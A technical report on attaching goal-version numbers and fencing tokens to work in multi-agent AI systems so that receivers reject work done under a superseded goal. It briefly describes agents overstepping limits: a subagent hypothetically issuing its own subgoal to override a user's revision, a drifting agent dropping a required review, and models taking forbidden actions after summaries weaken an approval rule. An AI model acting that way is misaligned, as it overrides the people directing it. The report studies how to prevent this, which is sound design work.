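# Versioned objectives and fencing tokens: rejecting work done under a superseded goal

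## How work outlives its goal, and what a fencing token does

A versioned objective is a goal with a number that increases each time someone changes the goal. A fencing token is an increasing number that a program sends with each request so that the receiving component can refuse requests from an earlier period. The token comes from distributed systems, in which programs on several machines cooperate by exchanging messages. Engineers have used such numbers since at least the mid-2000s to stop a machine that has lost its authority from overwriting newer data. In 2026, several researchers applied the idea to AI systems in which multiple language models share one job.

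A related problem in such systems is that work started under the old goal carries on after a person changes the goal partway through. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026), a design for factory software, uses "stale intent" for the failure that arises when nobody manages the validity of an objective over time. The remedy this report examines is to give each state of the goal a number, called a *goal version*, attach that number to the work, and refuse work whose number is out of date.

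The *orchestrator* divides a goal into tasks and assigns each one to a *subagent*, a model-driven worker that carries it out. The *receiver* is any component that applies an effect, such as a database, a mail service or a code repository. The *goal register* is the single authoritative record of the current goal and its version.

### The price notices

Suppose a company asks its AI system to tell 12,000 customers about a price change. The system has an orchestrator, three subagents, a task queue, a shared memory and a mail service. The goal register is at version 7. Prices differ by country, so the orchestrator has split the job into 120 tasks, each covering 100 customers in one country. Thirty of the tasks cover customers in the EU.

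At 10:05 the user says to leave out the EU customers. The register moves to version 8, and version 7 becomes a *superseded goal*, one that a later version has replaced. Nothing else in the system has changed yet, and version 7 remains in at least four places.

The queue is the most visible. It holds tasks for French and Spanish customers, each a short record with a recipient list, a letter template and a price. The orchestrator wrote these records when the job still included the EU, and they look exactly like the tasks for Canada. A subagent that becomes free at 10:06 takes the next one and starts writing to customers in Lyon. The orchestrator could remove the EU tasks, but only if something prompts it to search the queue and it can tell which tasks the change affects.

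By 10:05, another subagent has written 40 of its 100 letters to German customers. Its instructions are in its context, the text that the model works from, and that text doesn't change between 10:04 and 10:06. Some frameworks don't interrupt running workers by design. In *CAIRN* (2026), a system for multi-agent exploration, changing a task's priority reorders the waiting tasks, but a running worker keeps its assignment. That default is sensible for priorities, but if it were applied to a change of goal, the subagent would finish the German batch.

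The orchestrator has also stored a plan in shared memory that lists the countries in the order the system should write to them. A subagent that reads the memory at 10:10 may find the new goal with the old plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes the same problem in a warehouse. A planning agent stores a shipping plan based on the third version of a customer's requirement. The customer cancels, which creates a fourth version, but nobody rewrites the plan. Later, another agent fetches the latest version of both the requirement and the plan, follows the plan, and ships the cancelled order.

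Chen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by running 30 workflows with no check on the plans. Only 3 of the 30 acting agents held an outdated copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original requirement. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan. The researchers defined their measure of a stale plan after looking at these runs, and they treat the result as motivation for a later controlled test, so 15 in 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. The runs do show that delivering the new goal to every agent is not enough, because decisions made under the old goal remain in memory as separate records.

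The last place is the network. At 10:04:58 a subagent sent the mail service a request to post 100 notices to customers in Italy. Two seconds later the request is still in transit, perhaps in a buffer or waiting for a retry. The subagent has finished with it, so only the mail service can still stop it. Clearing the queue, messaging the subagent or correcting the plan will have no effect on it.

All of this is *stale work*, meaning a task, plan, result or pending action that depends on a part of the goal that has since changed. Work can be old without being stale. The Canadian tasks also date from version 7, but the user's change at 10:05 did not affect anything they depend on.

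Users sometimes change course while work is running. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, found a new message waiting behind unfinished work in 118 of 5,825 recorded coding sessions, although some such messages are ordinary follow-ups. When a revision arrives, they divide the work into completed, running and pending. Their system stops affected running work, keeps affected pending work from starting, and redoes whatever the new goal still needs. It can do this selectively because it records what each task has read.

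### Tokens 33 and 34

Engineers developed the fencing token for the same problem as the request on its way to Italy, but in a setting where several programs share a file and only one should change it at a time. A lock service grants the lock to one program and makes the others wait. A program that crashed while holding the lock would keep it forever, so practical systems put a time limit on it. The lock is then a *lease*, a permission to rely on a piece of information until a stated time, in this case that nobody else holds the lock.

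*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows how a program that takes a lock, reads a file, changes the contents and writes them back can still damage the file, even with a perfect lock service. To prevent this, the lock service should hand out a number with each lock, one higher every time, and the program should send that number with its write.

1. Client 1 takes the lock and gets token 33.
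2. Client 1 pauses. The usual cause is garbage collection, during which the language runtime halts a program to reclaim memory. The pause lasts longer than the lease.
3. Client 2 takes the lock, gets token 34, and writes to the store, sending 34 along with the data.
4. Client 1 resumes. It has not registered that its lease has run out, so it carries on where it stopped and sends its own write with token 33.
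5. The store has already processed a write with token 34. It refuses the write with token 33.

Without the numbers, the store would accept the late write and client 2's changes would be lost. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug. Garbage collection pauses are normally short, but Kleppmann cites cases that lasted several minutes. Programs also stall for many other reasons, such as a slow disk or an overloaded processor.

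Having client 1 check its lease just before it writes does not solve the problem, because the client can pause between the check and the write. Network delays can cause the same failure even if the client never pauses. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. With a delay like that, a client could find its lease valid and send a write immediately, but the write could arrive long after another client had taken the lock. No change to the client can prevent this, so whatever receives the write has to do the checking.

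The store must refuse any token lower than the highest it has received. Kahuna's *Fencing Tokens*, the documentation of a lock service, gives the same rule and adds that every downstream service must apply it. Receivers therefore have to be modified to check tokens. The rule also requires token numbers that only ever go up. Kleppmann criticizes Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis data store, for lacking such numbers. Redlock gives each holder a random value, which is unique but has no order, so a store that receives two of them cannot determine which was issued later. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann accepted some of its points but kept his conclusion.

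Some systems use a different test. S2, a data-streaming service, requires the token on a write to exactly match the one currently in force. According to its documentation, the mechanism is cooperative, so a write without a token still goes through. The same limit applies to any fencing system whose receiver doesn't require a token.

### Sequencers and terms

The idea is older than Kleppmann's example. It rests on the *epoch*, a period under one authority or decision, identified by a number that only rises. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's internal lock service, which uses epochs. Each lock in Chubby has a generation number that goes up whenever the lock passes from free to held. The holder can ask for a *sequencer*, a short string containing the lock's name, the mode in which it is held (exclusive or shared) and the generation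 number. The holder passes this string to any server whose work the lock should protect. The server checks the sequencer against its own up-to-date copy of Chubby's records or against the most recent sequencer it has seen, and refuses the request if the sequencer is no longer valid.

Burrows stresses that this takes little code to add. Suppose several servers elect a master, which writes to an existing file server. The master needs one statement to take the lock and one extra number in each write request. The file server needs one if-statement to reject writes whose number is too low.

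Google could not change every server at once, so Chubby also has a fallback for servers that cannot check tokens. When a lock's holder fails, nobody else may take the lock for a set delay of up to one minute, which gives late requests time to arrive before the lock changes hands. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a packet 90 seconds late, as in the GitHub incident, would arrive after even the longest delay had ended.

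The Raft consensus algorithm uses the same kind of number more widely. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft as an easy-to-understand way for a group of servers to agree on a single sequence of commands. Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. A server rejects any request with an old term number. Servers also exchange term numbers whenever they communicate. A server that sees a higher number adopts it, and a leader that finds its own term out of date steps down immediately. Term numbers therefore also let servers learn that an old term is over, whereas the number in Kleppmann's example has no effect until a late write is rejected.

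Recent work on AI agents uses fencing tokens almost unchanged. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives every task an ownership epoch that increases each time the system reassigns the task. The shared target, such as the head of a code branch, rejects any write from an older epoch. This guards against the problem Kleppmann describes, in which a worker keeps running and writing after its lease expires because nobody has told it to stop.

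*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proves a guarantee for this kind of arrangement, in which operations pass through a gateway. Suppose the caller stops waiting for an operation sent under one epoch, and a controller then installs a later epoch. If the gateway has not accepted the operation by then, it cannot accept it afterwards. The gateway either refuses a late request or returns the outcome it had already recorded, so the request has no new effect. The proof requires that the system free the old operation's budget for new work only once it has evidence that the operation has ended. The proof fails if the system treats a timeout or the end of a worker's lease as that evidence.

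### From locks to goals

A lock token identifies who may write, while a goal version identifies what the work is for. Either can be out of date while the other is current.

At 10:06, the subagent writing to German customers has a valid lease on its task. No other subagent has the task, and its ownership epoch is the highest there is. Every check in the previous two sections, from Chubby to the coding agents, would let its request through, even though the letters should not go out. A different error can occur when a subagent stalls on a Canadian task and the orchestrator gives the task to a replacement. If the first subagent then wakes up and sends its letters, they are consistent with version 8, since the company still wants to write to Canada. The mail service must still refuse them, or 100 people will get the notice twice. To catch both errors, a system needs both the objective's version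 number and the ownership epoch.

Jarmak makes a similar separation for code. One identifier records who owns a task, and another records which revision of the repository the worker started from. Without the second, a system cannot represent a common failure, where the tests passed but ran against a revision three merges old. Jarmak writes that holding the current epoch confers "the right to be evaluated, not a presumption of correctness". None of the scheme's seven identifiers is a version of the goal. The scheme treats the intent behind a piece of work as stable, an assumption the user breaks at 10:05.

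The separation also means that a goal version cannot show whether an action was authorised. Chen and colleagues note this limit in their own check, which compares the inputs behind a plan with the current ones. A letter written under version 8 is current, but it is still forbidden if the subagent that wrote it has no right to use the mail service.

Unlike a goal, a lock also guards a definite thing. In Kleppmann's example, every write to a file passes through one store, so "the highest token seen" has a clear meaning. The price change may reach customers through the mail service, but subagents working on the same goal might also be updating the customer database and the public price list. Each of these receivers has its own history, so one that has not yet received version 8 would still accept version 7 under the highest-seen rule. Much of the work never reaches a receiver. The German batch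 costs money while the model is writing it, so by the time the mail service refuses the letters, the company has already paid for them.

The most important difference for the design is how much old work is still useful. When a lock passes from client 1 to client 2, the store should reject everything client 1 sends under its old token, and it can do this by comparing two numbers, without looking at the contents of the write. When the goal changes from version 7 to version 8, 90 of the 120 tasks are exactly as useful as before. A mail service that refused every request marked 7 would block letters to EU customers, but it would also delay the letters to everyone else until the system reissued or redid those tasks under version 8.

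How much completed work remains usable after a goal is revised depends on what the revision changes. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has searched for hotels, filtered the results by location, and then filtered them by rating.

- If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results stand and the agent has one more step to do.
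- If the user drops the wish for a fancy hotel, the rating filter goes and the rest stands.
- If the user would rather be near the airport, the location filter is wrong, and so is the rating filter, because it worked on the wrong list of hotels.

The third case is awkward because nobody mentioned ratings, so a check that looked only at whether the rating requirement had changed would keep a worthless result. Each piece of work also depends on whatever the work before it depended on, and a single number on each piece does not record this.

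Two measurements suggest that the savings are large enough to be worth some trouble. On CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks, Chowdhury found that results which stayed valid after a typical revision made up 43% of the cost of starting again, but those revisions came from templates, not people. Qi and colleagues hand-picked 20 revisions from real coding sessions. Three affected the whole job or a single unbroken chain of steps, ten mainly called for redoing everything from some point onward, and six seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. In the remaining case there was no useful moment to step in. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so the proportions are rough. They also warn that a branch which looks independent in a transcript may depend on the revised material in ways the transcript does not show.

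The mail service can tell from the number 7 on a task that the goal has changed since the orchestrator wrote the task, but not whether the change concerns Canada. To determine that, the system also needs a record of what version 8 changed and what each task relied on.

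## Issuing a goal version: who may change the number, and what it covers

Version 8 starts as a message. A person or a component has to decide that the message changes the goal, and the goal register has to check that whoever wrote the change was working from version 7. The register stores the new text and moves to version 8 only after both steps.

### Revision or follow-up

The 10:05 message clearly changes the goal, because leaving out the EU changes who should get a letter. If the user had only asked how many letters had gone out so far, the goal would have stayed at version 7. Recorded sessions suggest that a system would often be wrong if it skipped reading messages and treated every one that arrived during running work as a change of goal.

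*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs. Qi and colleagues drew the 5,825 sessions they analysed for REVISE from this collection. A message waited in a queue in 657 of them. The 118 sessions mentioned earlier are those in which the agent visibly kept working before the message reached it, which happened 174 times in total. Qi and colleagues also looked at 167 replies that the agent completed while a message was waiting. Half of these replies continued for more than 5.54 seconds after the message joined the queue, one in twenty for more than 56.55 seconds, and the longest for 853 seconds, or about 14 minutes. Stopping early would therefore usually save little work, but occasionally a lot.

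The timing doesn't show whether the message changed anything, so Qi and colleagues read 30 of the events. Twenty were revisions and ten were not. They chose the 30 for variety, taking all nine of the rarer kinds (such as a message arriving during a tool call) and seven from each of three bands of waiting time, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common harmless messages are. The ten harmless messages are still enough to rule out the shortcut, which would have issued a new goal version for each of them although nobody had changed the goal.

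A person or a model has to interpret the message, and people do this fairly well. Two SWE-chat researchers separately labelled 90 messages as pushback against the agent's work or not, and agreed on 85. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, matched the final human labels on 83 of 100 messages, and the cheaper model they used for the full collection matched 79. Newer models may do better.

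A goal register needs to detect changes to the goal, though, which are not quite the same as pushback. "This still doesn't work" is pushback but leaves the goal unchanged. Under the labelling rules, "change the button color to blue" counts as normal progress, although it makes any work that relies on the old colour stale. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions, so a register that treated pushback as revision would issue a new version for nearly every second message.

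Another SWE-chat label comes closer, separating users who correct how the agent pursues a stable goal from users who change the goal itself, such as one who first wanted to hide a command and then wanted to remove it. By this label, users change their minds in 4.6% to 8% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two people agreed on this label in 71 of 90 sessions, and the best models reached 69%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for pushback, because this label has four categories and covers a whole session. They do suggest that careful readers sometimes disagree about whether a goal has changed.

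If the system misses a revision, customers in Lyon get a letter they shouldn't, whereas if it mistakes a follow-up for a revision, it only rechecks some work and no customer notices. So when a message is unclear, it makes sense to hold the next letters and ask the user. Agents rarely do this at present. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

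A model can help interpret the message without having the authority to change the goal. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which a component can translate a request into a structured task contract, but the person in charge, or a policy service that this person trusts, must approve the contract before the system enforces it. For the price notices, the orchestrator could draft "all customers except those in the EU" and the user would confirm it. A sentence in a customer's email asking the company to skip the EU would not change the goal, however much it resembles an instruction.

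The number also shouldn't rise when only the plan changes. *When the Plan Changes* (2026), a study of coordination between agents, separates the authoritative objective from each agent's plan and the ongoing work. If the orchestrator decides to write to Canada before Australia, it has a new plan for the same goal.

### Two corrections at once

Suppose the user and a colleague both open version 7 of the goal at 10:04. The user removes EU customers, the colleague corrects the new price's start date, and each saves the whole text. The user's save arrives first and becomes version 8, but the colleague's copy still includes the EU. If the register kept the last text it received, version 9 would have the right date but would also bring back the EU customers, which nobody asked for.

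*Compare-and-swap* prevents this. Each proposed change includes the number of the version its author started from, and the register accepts the change only if that version is still current. The user's change is based on version 7, which is current, so the register accepts it and moves to version 8. The colleague's change is also based on version 7, so the register now rejects it. The colleague then has to open version 8 and correct the date there, which produces version 9, with the new date and without the EU.

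The comparison and the write must happen in one step, or two changes could both pass the comparison before either is saved. A blog post by Jones shows how a database lock achieves this when two users edit the same record. The second request waits until the first has saved its change and raised the version, and then fails the check. REVISE applies the same rule to revisions of a running job. *SEPM* (2026) applies it to procedures that a group of agents stores in memory, where a failed comparison leaves the active version unchanged.

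With only a refusal, the colleague would have to work out what had happened. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a more helpful response for coding agents that share files. A refused agent gets the current text, a list of changes since it last read the file, and the names of any other files it relied on that are now out of date. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents can't keep spoiling each other's edits. With the same help, the colleague would see that the EU was gone and would have a short time to save the new date before anyone else could make a change.

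Some systems, such as *AstronOS* (2026), software for running agents on long tasks, retry a refused update by merging it again with the newest record, without asking anyone. That would work for the date, which has nothing to do with the EU, but not if the colleague had asked to write to the EU customers first, since the merged goal would set an order for customers it excludes. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that answer to different people, records such a conflict separately, with a severity and each side's position, and always leaves a way for a human to decide. Compare-and-swap can't settle the disagreement, because the colleague could read version 8, put the EU back on purpose and save it as version 9. The register would accept that change, so permissions have to determine whether the colleague may make it.

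A lost reply can look like a conflict too. Suppose the register moves to version 8, but its confirmation never reaches the user's app. The app sends the same change again, still naming version 7, and the register rejects it as if someone else had changed the goal. The store in *A Building as a Repository* (2026), which holds building designs that agents write, avoids this by computing each revision's identifier from its content. When the same revision arrives twice, the store detects the duplicate and leaves the current version unchanged.

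### What one number covers

Once the register reaches 8, the system must check work marked 7 before it goes further. How many of the 12,000 notices need checking depends on what the version number covers.

With one counter for the whole system, all of them are suspect, including the 9,000 for customers outside the EU. If the system is preparing a sales report for someone else, that report becomes suspect too.

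Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, keep a separate number for each group of work. Their system, RETIRE, works inside the server that runs the language model and manages the handover from an abandoned run to its replacement. They define a *scope* as the work that the system replaces together. To replace it, the software that manages the agents makes the call

SUPERSEDE(s, e, e+1, X′, C)

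where s is the scope, e is its current version, e+1 is the version that takes over, X′ is the revised context for the model, and C states when the new run may reuse anything from the old one. Each scope has exactly one current version, and a change to one scope leaves the others alone.

The server doesn't choose the scopes, so the orchestrator would have to group the price notices before it knew what the user would change. If it had grouped the tasks by country, it could retire the groups for EU countries, and only those 3,000 notices would be suspect. If it had made one group per subagent and each subagent had some EU tasks, all three groups would need a new version and all 12,000 notices would still be suspect. Grouping by country also wouldn't help if the user changed the wording for business customers, who are in every country.

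Leaving out the EU is also difficult because nothing replaces those letters. RETIRE distinguishes a cancellation without a successor from a replacement. A goal register that numbers its groups needs a similar way to close a group. Otherwise, version 7 would remain current for France, and the French letters in the queue would pass the version check.

The third option is to number each clause of the goal, such as the recipients, the price and the letter template. REVISE does something like this, giving each item a version and recording which part of the item a revision changed. The user's correction at 10:05 changes only the recipients clause, but every task took its customer list from that clause, so all 12,000 notices are suspect. Singling out the 3,000 requires a separate number for the recipients in each country.

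| What has its own number | Notices suspect at 10:05 | Suspect but still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Each subagent's group of tasks | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Each country's group of tasks | 3,000 | 0 |
| The recipients clause as a whole | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| The recipients clause, split by country | 3,000 | 0 |

Splitting the number by clause means that each task must carry a number for every clause it relies on. A correction that changes two clauses must also raise both numbers at once, or a subagent might read the new recipients with the old price. It is simpler to keep one counter for the price-notice goal and have the register record what each version changed. Any component can then compare 7 with 8, and one that needs more detail can look up the entry for version 8 and find that the only change was the removal of the EU recipients.

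### Generation and observed generation

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, numbers desired states in much this way. Each object's record has a part called the spec, where users describe what should be running, and another called the status. Programs called controllers try to make the machines match the spec and report the result in the status. Kubernetes' *API Conventions* recommend separate permissions for the two parts, so that users can write the spec while controllers can only read it. The system also sets each object's *generation*, a number for its desired state that only increases.

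Kubernetes' design document *KEP-5067* describes how generation numbers work for pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. The server gives a new pod generation 1 and adds 1 whenever someone changes its spec. It ignores any generation number that a client sends. Changes to the status don't raise the number, and neither do most changes to labels and other descriptive data. The same rules suit a goal register. A subagent's progress report shouldn't create a new goal version, and a subagent shouldn't be able to choose the version number.

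The other half of the scheme is *observedGeneration*, a status field in which the kubelet, the program that runs pods on a machine, records the generation it was working from. In an example from Kubernetes' *KEP-1623*, an object is at generation 12 but its status report is marked 9, so the report is out of date. Likewise, if a subagent reports that everything is going to plan and marks the report 7, the orchestrator still knows nothing about progress on version 8.

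The number the kubelet reports is the latest generation it has seen, even if it hasn't finished making the change. After an update to a container image, for instance, the status can show the new generation while its other fields still describe the old image. Similarly, a subagent that reports 8 has received the instruction to leave out the EU, but it may still be sending a letter to Germany.

A pod can also behave differently while its generation stays the same, because some programs read the pod's labels, and editing labels doesn't change the generation. This is intended behavior in Kubernetes. The price notices have the same gap. If someone corrects a customer's country in the database from Spain to Canada, that customer should now get a letter, but the goal's text and number stay the same.

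Restarting the count causes a different problem. Kubernetes can start a pod from a file on the machine itself, and when that file changes, it deletes the pod's record and creates a new one at generation 1. If someone deleted the price-notice goal and recreated it at version 1, a leftover task marked 7 would look newer than anything in the new job. Kubernetes also gives every object a unique identifier, which distinguishes a new object from a deleted one with the same name. Tasks should carry such an identifier for the goal alongside its version.

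As support.tools' *Kubernetes apply client side vs server side* explains, Kubernetes uses resourceVersion, a separate field from the generation, for compare-and-swap. The resourceVersion changes every time the object is modified, and the server refuses an update that carries an outdated value. This separation matters for any register that also stores progress notes, because with a single number, every note a subagent saved would look like a new goal.

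### When version 9 repeats version 7

At 10:20 the user decides to include the EU after all. The register moves to version 9, which has the same text as version 7. Are the EU letters from version 7 valid again?

The events between 10:05 and 10:20 matter because a letter can't be adjusted after it has gone out. For many other systems the detour wouldn't matter. If a Kubernetes user changes a value from 2 to 5 and then to 3, the system can go straight to 3, because only the latest desired state counts.

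A counter gives versions 7 and 9 different numbers, so the 3,000 EU notices stay suspect even though they are exactly what the user now wants. The alternative is to identify each version by a *content hash*, a short code computed from its text. The same text always gives the same code, so versions 7 and 9 would share one and all the old EU work would pass.

Some of the earlier work should still be rejected. Suppose the orchestrator cancelled the EU tasks at 10:08 and then, under version 9, issued new ones for Italy. The request from 10:04:58 to post 100 Italian notices is still waiting for a retry. Its hash matches the current goal, so the mail service accepts it and the customers get the letter twice. Programmers call this the ABA problem, in which a value that has gone from A to B and back to A looks as if it had never changed. It also weakens compare-and-swap. A colleague who opened version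 7 at 10:04 could save a change at 10:22 and pass the check without having seen that the EU had been removed and restored. Like Redlock's random values, hashes also have no order.

Hashes also don't reliably match when the goal is the same. If the user types "include the EU again", the new text may differ from the original by a few words and get a completely different hash. *A Building as a Repository* computes its hashes from a fixed standard form of each design, and goals would need a standard form too.

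That system uses both methods. The hash names a revision, and a separate pointer, which moves only by compare-and-swap, shows which revision is current. In a goal register, the counter can replace the pointer. The number 9 identifies the current version, and the orchestrator can use the matching hash to see that the old EU tasks are worth checking again, then reissue the ones nobody has sent under version 9. Under a similar rule from Zhu and Wang, a new task contract starts a new run, which may take over steps from an earlier run only if the contract explicitly admits them.

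The goal register has to keep version 7 on record so that later versions can be compared with it. *SEPM* keeps superseded versions in its history, but its agents retrieve only the active one. The main table in *AstronOS* holds only the latest revision, so a goal register built that way would have no earlier version to compare with version 9.

### Subgoals that agents write

Agents also set their own subgoals. A subagent that finds a dozen outdated addresses may decide to look up the new ones before it carries on. This is useful, and the user doesn't want to approve every step. But if writing a subgoal created a new goal version, an agent could overrule the user. At 10:06 the subagent with the German batch might decide to finish it, since 40 of the 100 letters are ready. If that decision became version 9, it would supersede the user's version 8, and the mail service would accept the letters.

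A subgoal must therefore inherit its version from the task it came from, not copy the current number from the register. The German batch belongs to version 7, so a subgoal written for it at 10:06 is also version 7 work. If the system marked the subgoal 8 because the register was at 8, stale work would look current.

In Zhu and Wang's design, each run has one person in charge and one approved task contract, whose epoch never changes during the run. The agent builds a graph of subgoals under that contract. The system tracks four values: the contract's epoch, the version of the policy in force, the version of the relevant facts about the world, and the revision of the subgoal graph. Adding or replacing a subgoal raises only the graph's revision. Opening a new epoch requires a new contract and the approval of the person in charge.

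Each new subgoal needs evidence that it stays within its parent. Both the parent and the contract must still allow every sequence of actions that the subgoal allows, given the steps already taken. The subgoal can't claim more resources than the parent or drop a duty that the parent still has. In one example, an agent must repair a failed deployment and may choose new code, record a review and send live traffic to the code. A drifting agent replaces its subgoal with "production responds" and leaves out the review. Each remaining action is on the permitted list, so checking actions one at a time would accept them all. By comparing the new subgoal with its parent, the system rejects it before any traffic moves. The evidence also lists the four values it relied on, and if any has changed, the system must authorise the subgoal again.

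The researchers tested the scheme on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case stayed within the task's contract and the other drifted. The scheme completed all 48 legitimate cases and stopped all 48 that drifted, refusing 43 and sending 5 back for new authorisation because their evidence was out of date. A strong alternative, which checked the whole planned sequence of actions but not the versions, let those 5 through, along with 6 others. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and no language model took part, so the results show that the rules work as intended in these situations, but not how often real agents write subgoals that drift.

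The scheme assumes that one person is in charge, so it does not cover the case where the user and the colleague both correct the goal. Any change to the graph also makes the evidence for neighbouring subgoals out of date, even if they are unrelated to the change. If three subagents were working on the price notices and one decided to look up a few addresses, the other two would have to get authorisation again, even though the goal was still at version 8.

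## Carrying the version through queues, subagents and memory

A component can compare a piece of work with version 8 in the register only if the work carries its own version number. For the price notices, the orchestrator writes the goal's identifier and version into each queue entry, along with the recipient list, the template and the price. The entry for Lyon carries version 7, and the subagent that takes it must put that number on every letter request it sends, every file it saves and the result it returns, even if the register has reached 8 by the time it finishes.

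Ordinary code should do this copying, because a model that has to repeat the version number in its own prose may drop it. The program that starts each subagent's model, gives it the task and forwards its requests can copy the number reliably.

### From the orchestrator to a subagent

Subagents often know only what the orchestrator gives them. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that writes computer-checked mathematics. Its subagents can't see the orchestrator's conversation and work from instructions, some files and a few background notes, which may include a memo from an earlier agent. In such a system, a subagent that starts at 10:06 learns about the EU only if the orchestrator includes the change in its task. The memo needs a version too, since its author may have worked under the old goal.

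Free text is a poor place for details that later steps rely on. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, describes an orchestrator that asked a coding subagent for a program to review contracts. The instructions mentioned attached files but left out "file_data", the name of the field that held their contents. The subagent's code looked under three other names, so the finished program never read the contract. A goal version mentioned in free-text instructions could be lost in the same way, which is a reason to give it its own field.

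In that benchmark, each call to the coding subagent starts a new conversation, but the files in its workspace remain. In the same setup, a subagent called at 10:12 under version 8 would not remember version 7, but it might find a recipient list that an earlier call had saved. Unless the list has its own tag, the subagent cannot tell that it still includes Germany.

### Summaries that weaken an instruction

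An instruction can also reach the next agent but no longer work as an instruction. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using tasks that lacked a required approval. One model reviewed the task and identified the missing approval. A second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the original rules.

When the handoff contained the reviewer's finding in full, the acting model never took a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the requirement, and the acting model took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. This could happen even when the approval was still in the handoff. In one example, it appeared as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

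The researchers then took a set of damaged handoffs and restored four fields: the instruction to stop, the missing approval, who could grant it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the acting model recognised the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they restored every field except the instruction to stop, recognition reached only 40.6%.

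The acting model was instructed to trust the handoff and not to stop for caveats alone, so the rates of forbidden action partly reflect that setup. Prompting the model to check authorisation cut those rates to 1.6% without repairing the handoffs. That helps at the last step, but the next agent to read the same handoff would still get the weakened version.

"Leave out the EU" could similarly become "EU customers may need separate handling". A structured field that holds the number 8 and the excluded region doesn't depend on how a model words its summary.

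Agents also summarise their own context when it grows too long. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this can silently erase an operator's rules, and that keeping the rules outside the summary is a low-overhead defence. It works only for rules that the system can extract and quote, but a version number and "leave out the EU" both qualify. The system also has to replace the protected copy when the goal changes. Otherwise the subagent would keep rereading version 7 after the rest of its context from that period was gone.

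### Merged memories

Systems with long-term memory merge entries to avoid storing duplicates. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the record of sources is usually the first thing lost, because merging replaces many sourced entries with one unsourced summary.

A deployed IBM system lost such records through an ordinary programming mistake. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system extracts short lessons from an agent's past runs and merges near-duplicates into guidelines. Each guideline records how many lessons went into it, and a later step uses that count to choose which guidelines the agent sees. An early version of the merging code rebuilt each guideline's data from a fixed list of fields. Any field not on the list disappeared without an error, including the count and a tag that another team relied on, and a new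 goal-version field would have been lost the same way.

The team's software now tests that merging preserves the total count. In one run, the system merged 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, and the counts on those guidelines must still add up to 290. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that, in general, if a later stage filters on a field, every earlier stage must preserve it. A similar test for goal versions would compare the versions behind the entries before and after each merge.

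A single version number doesn't work well for a merged entry whose sources have different versions. One note from version 7 might say to write to Germany after France, and one from version 8 might say to start with Canada. If the merged note kept only the higher number, the instruction about Germany would look current. If it kept only the lower one, the system would recheck the whole note, which is safe but wasteful. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) has a better rule, under which an updated entry inherits the source links of both the old entry and the new evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, also proposes recording who wrote an entry, when, and by what operation, because a later check can otherwise inspect only the text.

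The author matters because a user's instruction carries authority that a sentence in a customer's email does not. Both might say "skip the EU", and a merge could turn them into one memory with no record of who said it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether merging preserves the authority of the source when claims are otherwise identical.

### Three versions of one requirement

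A goal version tag is enough for a queue entry that comes straight from the goal. The country plan in shared memory may also depend on a cost estimate and a delivery schedule, each with its own versions. The *lineage* of a plan or result is the record of the inputs it came from and their versions. In the warehouse pilot described earlier, the plans named the customer's requirement in their text but had no link to the stored record, so no program could have checked them.

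Chen and colleagues propose a method called PlanFence that adds those links. Each shared item, such as the customer's requirement, has one owner, whose store holds the current version. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches the exact identifiers of the records that the agent worked from. Before an action with outside effects, such as shipping an order, the application declares which items the action depends on. PlanFence then compares three versions of each declared item x:

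- F(x), the *dependency frontier*, is the version that the plan came from.
- C(x) is the version in the local memory of the agent about to act.
- H(x) is the version that the owner reports as current.

For every declared item x, C(x) = H(x) means the agent has seen the latest information, and F(x) = H(x) means the plan came from it. Neither condition implies the other, and PlanFence releases the action only when both hold for every item.

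In the warehouse example, the acting agent has fetched the cancellation, which is version 4 of the requirement, so C and H are both 4. A check on the agent's memory would let the order go. The shipping plan still links to version 3, so F is 3 and PlanFence holds the order back. The possible combinations are:

| Situation | F | C | H | PlanFence's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the requirement | 3 | 3 | 3 | Release |
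| The customer has cancelled, and the agent has the old requirement | 3 | 3 | 4 | Fetch version 4 and ask for a new plan |
| The agent has the cancellation but an old plan | 3 | 4 | 4 | Ask for a new plan |
| The plan is new, but the agent has the old requirement | 4 | 3 | 4 | Fetch version 4 and ask for a new plan |
| The plan and the agent's copy are both new | 4 | 4 | 4 | Release |

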